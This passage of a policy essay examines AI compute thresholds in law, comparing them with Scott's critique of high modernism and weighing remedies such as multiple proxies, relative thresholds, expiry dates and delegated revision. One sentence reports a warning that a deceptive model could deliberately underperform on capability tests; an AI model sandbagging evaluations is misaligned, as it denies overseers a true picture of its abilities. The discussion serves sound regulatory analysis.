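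The drafters also lacked the confidence that defines high modernism. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 all included a way to update the threshold, because the drafters expected it to go out of date. The EU, however, has not changed its threshold. Even Dean Ball, who argued against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional, took Scott to mean that legibility is neither good nor bad in itself.

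High-modernist confidence is easier to find in technology companies than among regulators. Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* treats Facebook's failed ambition to connect the world through algorithms as closely related to planned cities such as Brasília. A company that intends to automate scientific research seems closer to high modernism than an official who asks it to file a report.

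### Whether a hard cap comes closer

A hard international cap would come closer to Scott's pattern than a reporting threshold does. Mistakes do more harm under a ban than under a filter, so officials are under much more pressure to make the number fit what it is meant to measure. The controls on chips, techniques and research in MIRI's draft are a response to that pressure. Scott cites a finding that central coordination works well when conditions are known and unchanging and the task can be treated as a closed system. The draft's limits on research are an attempt to make AI such a system.

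The draft would also rely on state coercion in many countries, and one of its two leading governments, China's, is authoritarian. How much citizens could resist is harder to predict. Scott observes that emergencies help governments seize emergency powers, and a cap would probably be easiest to pass after a disaster.

Two differences remain. First, MIRI's staff don't claim to know how AI will develop, and that uncertainty is one of their reasons for wanting a cap. Second, Scott's planners needed the practical knowledge they suppressed. Supporters of a cap want researchers' knowledge to produce less, so they would count suppressing it as a success up to a point, because inspectors would still need people who understood the newest methods to tell training from ordinary use.

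Arms control suggests a more ordinary problem, which is that governments may look for ways around a limit. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. As Winter and Bullock recount, the Soviet Union then built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which kept it within the wording of the agreement. It did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979. A government under a compute cap could likewise shift its effort to inference, or present one training run as several.

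One proposed limit also rose even though better methods had made each operation more productive, which was a reason to lower it. Pistillo and colleagues note that in 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a moratorium above 10^24 operations. The plan that Miotti co-wrote two years later would ban training only above 10^27. Perhaps the limit rose because so many existing models had already passed the old one.

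### What each remedy makes worse

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Several proxies together | Omission, if crossing any one of them is enough | Overinclusion; or gaming, if a rule requires all of them |
| Compute as a filter, then capability tests | Overinclusion | Omission below the filter, and gaming of the tests |
| Thresholds relative to the frontier | Drift away from the leading models | Omission of older models that are still dangerous |
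| Expiry dates | Drift | Omission, if the rule lapses, and gaming by waiting |
| Delegated revision | Drift | Gaming of the revision process |
| Official discretion | Drift and omission | Unpredictability and favouritism |

The first two rows depend on simple arithmetic. Suppose that two measures each identify 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If crossing either line is enough, the rule catches

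1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent

of the dangerous models, but also 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent of the harmless ones. If a model has to cross both lines, the rule catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the dangerous models and only 1 percent of the harmless ones. Real errors overlap, which pulls both results back towards those of a single measure.

The 2022 chip rule covered only products that exceeded both of its thresholds, so the A800 escaped it by staying under one. Similarly, when a compute filter is followed by capability tests, only models that exceed both thresholds get the strictest safeguards. This design is good at sparing harmless models but poorly suited to catching every dangerous one. The tests are also easier to game than a count of operations. Heim and Koessler, who recommend the design, warn that a deceptive model could even underperform on them deliberately. Pistillo and colleagues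 mention a proposal to also monitor computing below the compute threshold, which would help reveal companies that split or outsource their runs.

A relative threshold can move in either direction. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations tied to them reaches

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26

after three years. A threshold tied to a fixed level of ability has to fall instead. Some researchers would calculate it in "effective compute", which adjusts a training total for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the threshold drops to 10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If it falls sixteenfold, the threshold drops to 10^25 / 16^3 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21.

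Nobody knows which of those rates is right, and the answer depends partly on a choice of benchmark that companies could game. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. They also think officials should be able to adjust any threshold that moves automatically.

Expiry dates suit the rules of thumb at the end of Scott's book, reproduced in Working Library's *Take small steps*. He tells planners to presume that they can't foresee the consequences, take a small step, stand back and observe, and favour what they can reverse. A threshold that lapses after two years forces somebody to review it. But companies then know how long they need to hold out, and a deadlocked legislature might not replace the rule. The effect of expiry also depends on what lapses. When one of the emergency cuts in MIRI's draft expires, for example, the looser limit returns.

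Rules can be revised faster when that power is delegated, though not as fast as officials sometimes promise. Winter and Bullock are encouraged that the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for its 2023 chip rule. They quote the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the H20 was later sold in China for about a year before the government restricted it. Officials with this power can also loosen a rule just as quickly, as they did for the H200.

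Discretion helps with cases that no drafter foresaw. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, and the NSA can change its test without telling anyone. But discretion makes a rule less predictable, and an official may interpret a vague standard more leniently for a favoured company. The Sherman Act partly avoids these problems because courts explain their decisions in public, and later companies can learn from them. Those decisions accumulated over more than a century of disputes about prices and competition. Regulators of advanced AI may not have that long, and a court could not remedy some of the harms they worry about.
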